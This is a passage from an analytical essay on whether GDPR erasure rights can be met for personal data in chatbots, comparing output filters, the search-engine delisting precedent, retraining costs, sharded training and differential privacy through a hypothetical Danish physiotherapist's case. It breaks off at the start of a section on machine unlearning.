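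Both readings are partly right, because they concern different things. Supervision has worked reasonably well where a company still needed something from the regulator, such as de facto permission to go ahead with training or a return to the Italian market. A company whose model is finished and earning money has much less reason to agree to expensive measures. The authorities obtained objection forms, notices and filters, all of which operate before training or after the model has produced its answer.

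Negotiation also leaves Dahl with little to cite, since the X case ended without a ruling on the law. A court or authority that has to explain its decision would need to say whether the weights contain a person's data and what the developer must do about them, and other people could then rely on the answer. Formal enforcement does not guarantee such a ruling either. If the Court of Rome had upheld the €15 million fine in full, Italians would have heard about their right to erasure on the radio, but the model would not have changed.

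Article 79 of the GDPR lets Dahl sue a company in the courts of the country where she lives without waiting for the Irish regulator, whether or not she has complained to an authority. The one-stop shop does not apply to courts. A Danish court could be the first to order a developer to remove a person from its model. It would also be the first to decide what evidence of removal to accept, and Dahl would have to pay a lawyer to bring the case.

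## Do output filters count as erasure?

Few people will sue a chatbot company in their local court. Hanne Dahl would start with the company's own request form. If she succeeded, the company would most likely add a filter that stops the chatbot from giving certain information about her but leaves the model unchanged.

### What the companies offer people who never signed up

OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* is the most detailed of these pages. Anyone can apply through the company's privacy portal, with or without an account. OpenAI treats "erasure", "right to be forgotten" and "objection" as names for one type of request, to stop certain information from appearing in ChatGPT's answers. On that page, OpenAI does not offer to remove anything from the training corpus or the weights.

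The applicant has to send the personal details in the answers, links to the chats, detailed reasons for removing the details, and proof of identity. Dahl could do this because she has seen the answer. Someone who has never used ChatGPT would first have to ask it about herself.

OpenAI then weighs nine factors, including the person's role in public life and the age, accuracy and sensitivity of the information. Dahl's depression should be a fairly easy case. Health information counts in favour of removal, though it may count for less here because she signed the post with her own name. The quarrel is harder because, although its age of more than ten years helps her, OpenAI also considers whether information helps users to judge someone's professional services. To contest the claim that she lost her licence, she would have to send evidence that she still has it, because OpenAI does not independently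 investigate disputed facts.

The other four companies offer less, or describe it more briefly:

- Google lets people object to its use of their data, or ask it to correct inaccurate data in the answers of its chatbot Gemini. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) directs them to a form in its help centre or to a "Report legal issue" option below the answer. The passage on these rights does not mention erasure.
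- Meta has one form for users and another for everyone else. Users of Facebook and Instagram can object to AI training without giving reasons, while people with no account have to supply more detail and supporting documents, according to the Hamburg data protection authority's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025).
- Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, lists deletion, correction, objection and restriction among people's rights. However, Anthropic also explains that it does not link personal data in its training material to specific individuals, which limits its ability to find someone's data. It asks people to send the prompt, the answer or the web addresses concerned. It will make a reasonable effort to correct a false answer, but warns that this may not always be possible.
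- xAI, the developer of Grok, likewise promises "reasonable efforts" to correct inaccurate answers about a person, according to the policy archive ConductAtlas. The European addendum to its privacy policy, which xAI (2025) put into effect in April of that year, also provides for deletion requests.

Meta's form for people without an account seems to have become narrower. An earlier version let them ask Meta to delete or block data it had obtained from third parties, as the title of gHacks' *Ask Meta to delete or block your personal data from third-party sources* indicates. The form now accepts only concerns about personal information in an answer from Meta's AI, according to Saltman's *Stop Meta AI From Using Your Facebook Data*, a guide on the site of a firm that sells software for deleting posts. Meta says on the form that it cannot tell which third-party data belongs to whom, so it does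 not let people access, correct or delete that data. Europeans may see other options, since Meta also says it reviews requests according to local law.

Objecting early matters because, as the Hamburg data protection authority told users in May 2025, training data enter a model irrevocably and an objection affects only future training. A year earlier, the same authority had argued that models contain no personal data. It could reconcile the two positions by distinguishing the influence of the data from the data themselves, but that would not help a user whose posts Meta has already used. Malta's authority, the IDPC, was more direct, warning in *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training* that irrevocably embedding data in a model may conflict with Article 17.

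Account holders get much better service. OpenAI received 751,976 deletion requests worldwide in 2024, completed 98% of them at least in part, and took less than 72 hours on average, according to its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026). It also completed nearly 99% of 76,626 correction requests. The figures do not separate requests about account data from requests about ChatGPT's answers. Most of the corrections presumably concerned accounts, because noyb says OpenAI told a public figure that same year that it could not correct his date of birth in ChatGPT's answers.

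### The chats that a court told OpenAI to keep

For part of 2025, OpenAI could not offer even account holders reliable deletion. The New York Times and other publishers were suing it in New York for copyright infringement and wanted its records of ChatGPT's answers as evidence. They feared that the users deleting their chats would be those who had made ChatGPT reproduce paywalled articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including those that users or privacy laws required it to delete. The order covered ordinary free and paid accounts, but not the versions sold to large organisations and universities.

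OpenAI objected, but a district judge left the order in place in June. The two sides later agreed to end it, and Judge Wang approved their agreement on 9 October. OpenAI no longer had to preserve new logs from 26 September onwards, but it had to keep those it had already set aside and continue preserving logs from accounts the publishers identified.

The order fitted awkwardly with the GDPR. The exception for legal obligations in Article 17(3) covers only those under EU or national law, so an American order would not have been enough. OpenAI would have needed the exception for legal claims. That covers defending a lawsuit, but only as far as keeping the data is necessary, and it is doubtful that defending this one required keeping every deleted chat from every European user.

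OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) again promises the usual deletion within 30 days. The dispute concerned ordinary logs, which OpenAI could delete but a court had ordered it to keep. The obstacle to erasing data from a model's weights is technical, and companies work around it by controlling what users see.

### How a filter works

Suppose that a company agrees to keep Dahl's depression out of its chatbot's answers. It can intervene at several points between her name appearing in a question and the reply appearing on the screen:

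1. The service checks the user's message against a list of blocked names. If it finds a match, it can refuse before the model runs at all.
2. It adds instructions that the user does not see, such as a direction not to discuss the health of private individuals. The model processes these as more text. They make a refusal much more probable, but they don't guarantee one.
3. If the chatbot searches the web, the service can discard certain pages before passing the results to the model.
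4. The model generates an answer. Refusal training of the kind that OpenAI uses does change the weights, but it makes the model less likely to give private information without necessarily removing it.
5. The service checks the answer, either as a whole or while the text is appearing, and cuts it off or replaces it if something on the list comes up.

Researchers call such measures inference-time interventions. Inference means running a model after training. In steps 1 and 5, simple software checks text against the list by comparing strings of letters. It is quick and predictable, but it cannot distinguish this Hanne Dahl from another person with the same name, or a mention of her illness from a mention of her opening hours.

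To filter text by its meaning, a company needs a classifier, a second and usually smaller model trained on examples of acceptable and unacceptable text. The classifier gives each message or answer a score, and the service blocks anything above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more disclosures but also blocks more harmless answers.

A filter can block far more harmless answers than disclosures. If a chatbot gives a billion answers a day and one in 100,000 reveals something private about an identifiable person, it makes 10,000 disclosures a day. A classifier that catches 99% of them misses 100. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other answers, it blocks about a million harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred blocked answers would contain a disclosure. The company could reduce the false alarms by running the classifier only when a name from its list appears, but it would then miss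 every disclosure about people not on the list.

### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name David Mayer. It would begin an answer, then stop at the name with a notice that it was unable to produce a response. Users soon found other names that had the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

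Some of these men had an obvious reason to be on a list. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT said he had been convicted in a bribery case in which he was the whistleblower. Turley, an American law professor, had written about a sexual harassment allegation that ChatGPT invented against him. Scorza was a board member of the Garante, which had blocked ChatGPT the year before.

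OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name David Mayer by mistake, and it lifted the block within days. Many users had guessed that the name referred to the British heir David Mayer de Rothschild, who told the Guardian he had never asked for its removal. A theatre historian named David Mayer had already had trouble with travel and post because a wanted Chechen militant used the name as an alias and American security lists included it.

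ChatGPT's block similarly affected people who shared a blocked name. While it was in force, no David Mayer could get help with a CV, and a teacher with a David Mayer in the class could not ask ChatGPT to sort the register. The blocked names of an Australian mayor and an American professor are no rarer than many others. A block on "Hanne Dahl" would stop ChatGPT from mentioning every Hanne Dahl in Denmark, including any who want customers to find them.

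The blocks also drew attention to the people they were supposed to protect. Strangers tested names, published the ones that were blocked and speculated about what each person wanted to hide. The CNIL has this danger in mind when it warns that a blacklist's effects can reveal who is on it. A chatbot that declined to discuss anyone's health, using the same words for everybody, would reveal much less than one that stops at a particular name.

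Journalists also found that OpenAI's models produced the names normally when accessed through its interface for software developers, so the block was in ChatGPT and not in the model behind it. A company that supplies the same model to many services has to filter a person's name in each one, or require its customers to do so.

### What filtering costs

To block Dahl's name, the company has to keep it, probably with the topic she wants it to avoid. It could store a scrambled code instead of the name and scramble each incoming name for comparison. That would hide the names from a casual reader, but anyone who knew the scrambling method could scramble the names in a telephone directory and look for matches.

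Having to keep a list of people for the filter is a real problem, but a smaller one than it sounds. Companies already keep the email addresses of people who object to marketing so that they know not to contact them. OpenAI also keeps a record of each deletion request so that it can verify that it complied. Even the opt-out list that the EDPB suggests for web scraping would require people to supply information that identifies them on the websites concerned. Keeping a short, secure list seems reasonable if the filter works and the company uses the list for nothing else.

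A filter that checks for a list of names fails when neither the question nor the answer contains the name. Someone might ask about the physiotherapist in Aarhus who fell out with her business partner in 2015, and the chatbot might reply that she had once written about her depression. Everyone who knows Dahl would recognise her. A classifier may catch the reference to an illness, but it would need a description of Dahl to identify her as the subject, and the company would have to store more about her to make the filter more accurate.

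If the company has only trained the model to withhold a fact, or told it not to rely on what it learned about her, live search can bring the fact back by fetching the newspaper's article and passing it to the model. The filter therefore has to cover search results as well. A list of blocked web addresses needs constant updating, because the newspaper can publish a new article on a new page. OpenAI reminds applicants that removing information from ChatGPT does not remove it from websites or search engines.

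People can also deliberately get around filters. Grasshoff and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt that filters could be much more than emergency measures for cases where every other remedy is disproportionate. They also cite research acknowledging that such measures do not meet the definitions of unlearning, because the data remain in the model.

### The comparison with search engines

OpenAI invites people to object to information that is "inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant, or no longer appropriate". The wording closely follows *Google Spain*, the 2014 judgment in which the Court of Justice recognised what became known as the right to be forgotten online.

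In 1998 the Spanish newspaper La Vanguardia printed two short notices about a forced property sale to recover Mario Costeja González's social security debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still returned them. The Spanish data protection authority refused to act against the newspaper, which had published the notices lawfully, but told Google to remove the links. The Court held that the law allowed this. A search engine is itself a controller, and when someone searches for a person's name, its organised overview of what the web contains about them intrudes on their privacy more than a single old page does. The search engine may therefore have to remove a link from the results for that name even if the page is lawful and stays online. The person's interests normally prevail unless the public has a stronger interest in finding the page, for example because the person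 has a role in public life.

The Court applied this to sensitive data in *GC and Others* in 2019, after Google had refused four people's requests to remove links to pages about matters such as their politics, religion and a criminal conviction. The ban on using special categories of data applies to a search engine operator only when it checks a link at someone's request, so it need not vet the whole web in advance. It can then keep the link only if this is strictly necessary for other people's freedom of information. The Court also held that even if the operator may keep links to pages reporting an early stage of criminal proceedings, it must arrange the results so that those showing the current legal position come first.

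The case for filters follows almost directly from the Court's remedy, which applied to the company that makes information easy to find and did not require it to delete the information at its source. A chatbot that answers a question about Dahl does what worried the Court in 2014, arguably more thoroughly, because it writes the profile itself. If a company can protect someone by removing a link, it should also be able to do so by blocking an answer. The ruling on criminal proceedings suggests a way to correct false answers too. The company could give the model the correct fact whenever a user asks about that person, much as a search engine puts the up-to-date page first.

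Filters also have practical advantages over changing the model. A company can switch one on in days, well within the month that the GDPR allows, and can adjust it if it blocks too much. A filter covers information from live search, which no change to the weights would remove. It can also stop a chatbot from repeating an invented story about someone who was never in the training corpus, where the model contains nothing about the person to erase. The industry has long preferred to deal with the problem in the outputs. *Generative AI and Privacy* (2024), a Google policy working paper, includes the recommendation "Focus on the Outputs".

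### Where the comparison fails

In its draft guidelines on scraping, the EDPB relies on *GC and Others* to let developers use filters for health data and other special categories for the time being. Privacy World, a blog by lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs, objects that the Court's reason for being flexible with search engines does not apply to developers. It argues that a search engine can always undo the harm to an individual by removing the link from the results for her name, and she can verify the removal. A developer cannot do the same with a trained model, because a filter stops the data from showing but leaves them in the weights.

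The lawyers similarly argue that filters shouldn't count in the developer's favour in the balancing test for legitimate interest. In their view, filters don't reduce the intrusion at all, so counting them means weighing the developer's effort instead of the effect on people. This goes too far, because it matters considerably to Dahl whether her patients can read about her depression by typing her name into a chatbot. A filter that prevents this reduces the harm, even though the company still holds the same amount of data.

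Delisting is also less complete than the argument assumes. A search engine removes the link only from the results for the person's name. The page stays in its index, the company's own copy of the web, and other search terms can still find it. The EDPB acknowledged in its 2020 guidelines on search engines that delisting does not erase the data from the source website or the search engine's index. On the same day as *GC and Others*, the Court also ruled that EU law does not oblige Google to delist worldwide. European law has therefore for years accepted as erasure a remedy that leaves the data on the company's own servers. This is the chatbot companies' best argument, stronger than the more familiar point that the newspaper's page stays online.

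A delisting still has clearer limits than an output filter, because it concerns one name and one web address. It is also easier to check, since Dahl can search for the name and look through the results. A chatbot has no such list, and its answers vary, so she has to trust the company's account of its filter, and the company has to find some evidence to give her.

The other difference is the reason for keeping the data. A search engine has a good reason to keep La Vanguardia's notices in its index, because someone researching forced sales in the 1990s may need them. The Court's compromise protects that reader as well as the debtor. The chatbot company can claim something similar for the newspaper article about Dahl's quarrel, which might help a user researching disputes between business partners. It has no comparable reason to keep her account of her depression in the weights, since nobody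 needs a language model to contain a private person's medical history. The company keeps it only because removing it is difficult. The analogy with search engines therefore works best for lawfully published news, whereas the EDPB's draft applies it to sensitive data.

The wording of the law has changed since *Google Spain*. The Court was interpreting a 1995 directive that gave people a right to "rectification, erasure or blocking", and a filter would fit easily under "blocking". The GDPR dropped that word from the right to erasure and created a separate right to restriction of processing in Article 18. This makes it harder to argue that hiding data is the same as erasing it, although the Court still treated delisting as part of the right to erasure in 2019.

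If the model contains Dahl's data, a filter is probably not erasure in the ordinary sense. An authority might still accept a filter as the most she can proportionately demand, as the CNIL does in some cases. But the company should then tell her that it has suppressed the information and that the model may still contain it. OpenAI does not make this clear when it uses "erasure" as another name for a request about ChatGPT's answers.

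### Could a filter satisfy an objection or a restriction?

Someone who objects successfully under Article 21 can require the controller to stop processing her data. Whether a filter achieves this depends on what counts as processing. A typical language model uses the same weights for every answer, so if they contain Dahl's data, the company arguably processes those data each time a user asks for a recipe. On that reading, only changing the model or switching it off would be enough. A court would more probably look at what the model is doing with the information and find that the company processes Dahl's data when it generates text about her.

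On this narrower reading, the position of the filter matters. If the service recognises her name in a question and refuses, the model never generates anything about her. If it checks only the finished answer, the model has already produced the sentence about her depression, which the service discards or perhaps stores in a log. The user doesn't see the information in either case, but only the first filter prevents the processing. A company that wants to satisfy an objection with a filter should therefore put one before the model as well as after it.

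Even then, a successful objection is one of the grounds for erasure in Article 17(1). Stopping the answers would satisfy the objection, but Dahl could still claim deletion of the data. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Recent regulatory developments in training artificial intelligence AI models under the GDPR* acknowledges that a company may never truly erase data from a model, though it can apply output filters.

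Restriction of processing seems a closer match than erasure. The GDPR defines it as marking stored data in order to limit their future processing, and its preamble lists making the data unavailable to users as one method, which is a fair description of an output filter. But while a restriction lasts, the controller can generally only store the data, unless the person consents or a narrow exception applies, such as for legal claims. This again raises a problem for filtered models, because their weights still take part in every answer.

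The company also cannot choose restriction as a substitute for erasure. Where the processing was unlawful, Article 18 provides for restriction only if the person opposes erasure and asks for restriction instead. For non-automated processing only, such as paper files, section 35 of the German Federal Data Protection Act allows restriction to replace erasure if the way the data are stored makes erasure impossible or disproportionately laborious and the person has little interest in it. The Digital Omnibus would allow something similar for special categories of data in AI models, which suggests that its drafters did not think existing law clearly did.

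Restriction would be most useful to Dahl while the company is still reviewing her request. Article 18 entitles her to it while the company checks the accuracy of a fact she disputes, and while it considers whether its grounds override her objection. OpenAI says it removes information from ChatGPT's answers after a review. If Dahl combined her erasure request with an objection and a request for restriction, she could argue that the company must switch on the filter immediately and decide about the model later.

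## Can retraining satisfy the request?

A filter can keep Hanne Dahl's depression out of the chatbot's answers while the company decides what to do about the model. The most thorough option is to delete her data from the training corpus and train a new model on what remains.

*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal formally. Running the training procedure *A* on the corpus *D* produces the deployed model, *A*(*D*). The forget set *F* contains the data that must be removed, and the retain set *R* contains everything else. Training on *R* alone produces the retrained reference model, *A*(*R*).

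Training involves chance, so two runs on the same corpus give different models. Exact unlearning is therefore defined in terms of probabilities. A procedure achieves it if it produces every possible model with the same probability as training on *R* would. Retraining from scratch does this by definition. Approximate unlearning edits the existing weights, and the evidence that it worked is usually weaker. At best, the edited model matches the reference model's answers to a list of test questions.

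Under the EDPB's draft on anonymisation, anything the reference model can still infer about Dahl does not depend on her data. A company that removes the right data and retrains therefore has a good argument that the new weights contain none of hers.

### What counts as her data?

If the company deletes Dahl's forum post and retrains, the new model could still learn about her depression from other text. Another member may have quoted the post in a reply, a second website may have copied the whole forum, or a friend may have written about the illness without giving her surname. The chatbot might then still describe her illness, even though the company has unlearned the post exactly.

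If she instead asked the company to remove every passage about her, the request would cover the newspaper article, which the company may have grounds to keep, and her clinic's website, which she presumably wants people to find. She would do better to name the fact (her depression), list the pages she knows of, and ask the company to remove those and any other passage that reveals it. The company would then have to search by meaning as well as by name, and judge the doubtful cases.

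Researchers often call retraining the "gold standard" of unlearning. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) puts the term in quotation marks because retraining directly removes only information that can be observed in the training data. The new model may still learn unwanted information as a pattern from other passages, and that information may appear in its answers. Removing different data also produces a different reference model, and the paper notes that deciding what to remove can involve difficult or even arbitrary choices.

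Even with a complete forget set, retraining does not guarantee that a model will stop outputting a person's information. A model that has learned what phone numbers look like may still generate a number that the company deleted. Bogen and colleagues also describe a user who enters public details about someone, such as their address and age, and gets an answer about their health because the model learned from data about people with similar details. Under the EDPB's draft, this answer would not show that the weights contain the person's data, but it could do the same harm as if they did. A company that has retrained may therefore still need its filter.

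Retraining can also reveal what the company removed. An outsider who saved the old model's answers can put the same questions to the new one and look for differences. Grasshoff and colleagues cite studies in which such comparisons made membership inference more successful, and one study that reconstructed the deleted data from simple models. Exact unlearning does not prevent this, but removing many people's data in one run should make it harder to single out any one of them.

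### What a training run costs

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million, took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and emitted the equivalent of about 150,000 tons of CO₂. These estimates are all rough because Epoch AI had to work from vague public statements by xAI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives less than half that figure for emissions, 72,816 tons.

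To finish the same work in 30 days, xAI would need about 340,000 H100s running continuously, roughly half the capacity of the largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's listing. To finish in three months, it would still need about 114,000.

Epoch AI found that training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects them to reach about nine months around 2027, after which longer runs would make little economic sense. On that trend, a run takes seven or eight months at the end of 2026, although the estimate is uncertain. A company that started retraining on the day Dahl's letter arrived would miss even the extended three-month deadline by months, and it would still have to test the new model.

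The cost looks less prohibitive compared with what the same companies already spend on computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Retraining repeats the final run with a slightly smaller corpus and needs few of those experiments. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about twenty times the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

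Newer models probably cost more to train than Grok 4. In 2024, Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would cost over a billion dollars by 2027. A leading developer could afford one extra run a year, though it would be expensive, but not a separate run for every request.

Retraining is more practical for small models. *IDSISA* (2026), a paper on faster unlearning, reports that full retraining took between two and ten hours for three small networks. An insurance company that trained its model on a limited set of claims could probably retrain it well within the month allowed.

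### Does Article 17 require it?

In a passage of *Algorithms that forget* that Grasshoff and colleagues quote, Juliussen, Rui and Johansen (2023) argue that full retraining is the only unlearning method with a proven guarantee, so a request for it has a legal basis in Article 17 and a company should carry it out to comply fully with the GDPR. The CNIL holds that the very high cost of retraining a large model can in principle justify a refusal. Its summary page, *AI and GDPR*, adds technical impossibility and practical difficulties as possible reasons.

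The wording of the GDPR favours Juliussen and his co-authors. Where a controller has made data public, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps to inform others of an erasure request, taking account of available technology and "the cost of implementation". Article 19 exempts a controller from notifying recipients if doing so would involve disproportionate effort. The duty to erase in Article 17(1) contains no such words, which suggests that the legislators left them out on purpose.

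Article 17 gives Dahl a right to a result and lets the controller choose how to achieve it. The argument for compelled retraining assumes that erasure needs a mathematical guarantee, but the EDPB treats a model as anonymous if the likelihood of extracting personal data is insignificant, even if it is not zero. If the company could show that a cheaper method achieved this for Dahl's data, that ought to be enough. Retraining is compulsory only if nothing else works. That may be the case today, but only because of the limits of current methods, since the law does not itself require retraining.

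The CNIL's main example does not show that cost alone can justify refusing to retrain a model. It concerns a public figure whose official functions a language model reports correctly, and a developer could probably refuse that request on grounds of freedom of information even if retraining were free. The ChatGPT taskforce took the view that a company cannot use technical impossibility as an excuse for non-compliance. This is compatible with the CNIL's position only if a company that is allowed to refuse retraining must still protect the person in some other way, and the CNIL treats filters as that protection.

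A more serious problem is that a developer could refuse every request by assessing each one separately, even though one retraining run would satisfy them all. A $490 million run for one physiotherapist is plainly disproportionate, but it costs $49,000 per person if 10,000 people have asked for erasure, and $490 per person if a million have. The CNIL allows developers to handle requests together in a periodic retraining, but it does not tell them to add the requests together when they judge whether the cost is disproportionate. They should have to, because otherwise the duty would never apply to the largest models, however many people asked.

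Under current law, Dahl would probably lose if she asked a court to order a full retraining for her alone within three months. She would have a better chance if she asked it to make the company leave her post out of a training run it already plans to do.

### Dividing the corpus into shards

A developer can reduce the cost of exact unlearning by planning for it before training. In the best-known method, which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced in 2021, the developer divides the corpus so that each deletion affects only part of it. They called it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

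1. The developer splits the corpus at random into *S* parts, called shards.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, in isolation from the others.
3. Within each shard it feeds in the text slice by slice, and saves a copy of the weights at each stage.
4. When a user asks something, the service runs all *S* models and aggregates their outputs. For a language model, it could average the probabilities they give to the next token.

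To delete Dahl's post, the developer finds the shard that contains it, goes back to the last copy of that shard's model saved before it trained on the post, and retrains from there without the post. The other models never saw the post, so this removes its influence as completely as retraining everything would.

The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. Suppose that the developer deletes *k* documents, each equally likely to be in any shard. A particular shard escapes one deletion with probability 1 − 1/*S*, and escapes all *k* with probability (1 − 1/*S*)ᵏ. The expected number of shards that need retraining is therefore

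*S*(1 − (1 − 1/*S*)ᵏ).

| Documents deleted | Shards to retrain, out of 20 | Shards to retrain, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (5%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| 10 | 8.0 (40%) | 9.8 (5%) |
| 100 | 19.9 (99%) | 78.8 (39%) |
| 1,000 | 20.0 (100%) | 198.7 (99%) |

With 20 shards, a hundred deletions would require retraining almost everything. The formula counts documents, so a request from one person who appears on ten pages would affect eight of the 20 shards on average. If one in a hundred of OpenAI's roughly 750,000 deletion requests in 2024 had concerned a document in the corpus, the company would have had to make more than 600 deletions a month, enough to affect about 191 of 200 shards.

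More shards also mean weaker models, since each model learns from less data. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) tests SISA with 5, 50 and 200 shards on three small classification tasks. On the task of judging whether sentences from film reviews are positive, going from 5 shards to 200 cut the time to retrain one shard from 0.19 seconds to 0.0035 seconds, but accuracy fell from 80.7% to 78.6%. Accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points on each of the other two tasks. These losses are modest, but the tasks are far simpler than writing, coding and answering questions on a broad range of subjects.

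Frontier developers would have to accept more than a small loss of accuracy. With 20 shards, each model would learn from a twentieth of the text, and the service would have to run 20 models for every answer. If the developer made each model a twentieth of the size to keep running costs down, it would have 20 small models instead of one large one. *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, explains that with more shards, each deletion takes less computation, but the developer has more models to train and maintain.

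*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls such methods rarely practical for modern language models because they need special training pipelines and far more storage. Storage seems to be the lesser problem. With 10 shards and 10 slices, *IDSISA* saves 100 copies of an image network, which take about 4.5 gigabytes. A hundred copies of a 70-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, would take 14 terabytes, which is not much for a company that stores a web-scale corpus.

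SISA also does not help with models already in service. Bogen and colleagues point out that nobody can retrofit it to a model trained in the ordinary way, such as Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3. SISA is more promising for fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model on its customers' records could put those records in small separate components and retrain only those components when a customer asks for erasure. This would not remove data that the original developer had already used.

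### Leaving the data out of the next model

Large developers keep training new models, so they can delete Dahl's post from the corpus now, keep the filter on the current model, and train the next one without the post. This costs almost nothing extra once they have found the post. It is in effect the periodic retraining that the CNIL describes, but on the developer's own schedule.

That timetable may be slow. Suppose that training runs take eight months and follow one another directly, and that Dahl's request arrives a week after a run has started. If the software has not yet reached her post, the company can still remove it from the remaining text. If it has, the current model will keep whatever it learned from the post, and the first model trained without the post will be ready almost 16 months after her request.

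A model with a new name may not come from a new training run either. A developer can release several versions by training the same weights further, and the later ones inherit what the first one learned. Grasshoff and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a model learns continually and every version depends on all the data that came before. The company should therefore tie its promise to Dahl to the next model it trains from scratch, and say when it will withdraw the older ones.

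Whether this is lawful depends on two deadlines. The company has one month to reply to the request, and it must erase the data "without undue delay." It could write to Dahl within a month that it has deleted the post from the corpus, switched on a filter and scheduled the next training run for a certain date. A court might accept an eight-month wait to erase the story about the quarrel, but a 16-month wait for health data would be harder to justify, especially if people could get past the filter.

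The old model may also pass the data on, because developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. Denain and Wu note that research budgets pay for generating synthetic data, and explain that competitors can train on a leading model's output. They cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. Chatbot answers also end up on web pages, where crawlers collect them.

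If the company used the old model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose, for example, the new corpus might contain a paraphrase of Dahl's post even after the original was removed, and a search for the original wording would miss it. The new model would then not meet the definition of exact unlearning, because part of its retain set would depend on the forget set.

None of this shows that personal data often spread this way. Synthetic arithmetic problems will not contain a physiotherapist's medical history. The risk is greatest with synthetic text about real people or text a model has derived from web pages, so a careful developer would record which model wrote each passage and from what source. The developer could then apply Dahl's deletion to the derived text as well.

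### Removing duplicates and identifiers before training

Personal data is easiest to remove before training. The CNIL asks providers to anonymise their training data as a priority or, if they cannot, to make sure that the finished model is anonymous. Removing duplicates helps because models memorise repeated passages far more readily. This would help Dahl if other sites had copied the forum, but at least one copy of her post would remain in the corpus.

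Software can also recognise phone numbers, email addresses and identity numbers by their format and delete them. Few users need a language model to know private phone numbers, so little is lost. Names are harder to remove, because a model trained without any names would know nothing about politicians or authors. Removing Dahl's name from her post might not protect her if the post still mentioned a physiotherapist in Aarhus and the year her illness began. Mentions of her depression also have no fixed format that software could recognise.

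### Differential privacy

Differential privacy takes a different approach. It limits how much any one piece of text can influence the model, whatever the text contains. Let *D* and *D*′ be two corpora that differ in a single unit, such as one passage. Training is differentially private if, for every set of outcomes *O*,

P[*A*(*D*) is in *O*] ≤ eᵋ × P[*A*(*D*′) is in *O*] + δ.

The smaller ε and δ are, the less difference the passage can make to the model. If both were zero, the model would come out the same with or without any given passage, so it could learn nothing from the corpus. Exact unlearning requires this equality only for the forget set and only after an erasure request, while differential privacy requires a looser version of it for every passage in advance.

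The usual method changes the training step to calculate how each passage would shift the weights, cap the size of that shift, add up the shifts from a large batch and mix in random noise. The model still learns grammar and widely known facts because thousands of passages push the weights in the same direction, but the noise obscures details that appear only once.

Google trained a language model with one billion parameters using differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes its training on a dataset of 13 trillion tokens, with an average of more than half a million passages in each step. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

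For example, without Dahl's post, the model might produce her eight-digit phone number by luck once in 100 million answers. Since e² is about 7.4, including the post in one sequence can raise that rate to at most 7.4 in 100 million. The rate imagined earlier for an ordinary model was one in a thousand.

The ceiling rises steeply if the number appears in more than one sequence, because the factor applies again for each additional sequence. With three sequences it is about 1 in 250,000, with seven about 1 in 80, and with ten the guarantee no longer rules out anything. Google's team sampled some documents up to seven times, and each repeat counts as a separate unit under the guarantee. These are worst cases, and the real probabilities may be far lower. The team tested about a million passages by entering 50 tokens and checking the next 50. It detected no memorisation, whereas all the ordinary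 Gemma models had memorised some text.

The protection lowers the model's quality. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma answered 11% of questions correctly, against 40% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size. Google's team compares its usefulness with that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. VaultGemma is also very small compared with the models behind commercial chatbots, and nobody has yet shown publicly how the method would affect a model of their size.

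Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that differential privacy can make a model less factually accurate, which matters particularly for data protection. They fine-tuned an older open-weight model on Wikipedia articles it had never seen, with and without differential privacy, and measured the share of correct claims in articles it wrote. On AI topics, the share was 37.7% without differential privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. Before fine-tuning, the model had scored 32.9%, so at ε = 8, the stricter setting, it had learned nothing useful about these topics. VaultGemma also made more factual errors than the ordinary Gemma models.

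The private models wrote false statements in place of what they had failed to learn. Human raters found the same tendency, although their judgements did not always agree with the automatic scores. A chatbot trained this way would be much less likely to reveal Dahl's depression, but it might be more likely to say falsely that she had lost her licence, and the GDPR protects her against both.

Differential privacy also does not carry out an erasure request. Xu and colleagues note that it bounds the influence of training data under its assumptions, but does not remove particular information when someone later asks. A developer might argue that differential privacy makes its model anonymous under the EDPB's test, so Article 17 does not apply to the weights. That could work for a person mentioned in a single passage, but the test covers every data subject, and a guarantee for each sequence gives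 little protection to someone who appears in dozens of sequences.

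## How does machine unlearning work?

Machine unlearning begins with a finished model, whereas a developer has to build differential privacy into training from the start. When Hanne Dahl asks a chatbot company to erase her forum post about her depression, the company keeps the model's existing weights and trains it briefly to undo the post's effect. If this worked perfectly, the company would get the same result as retraining without the post, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

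### The formal goal

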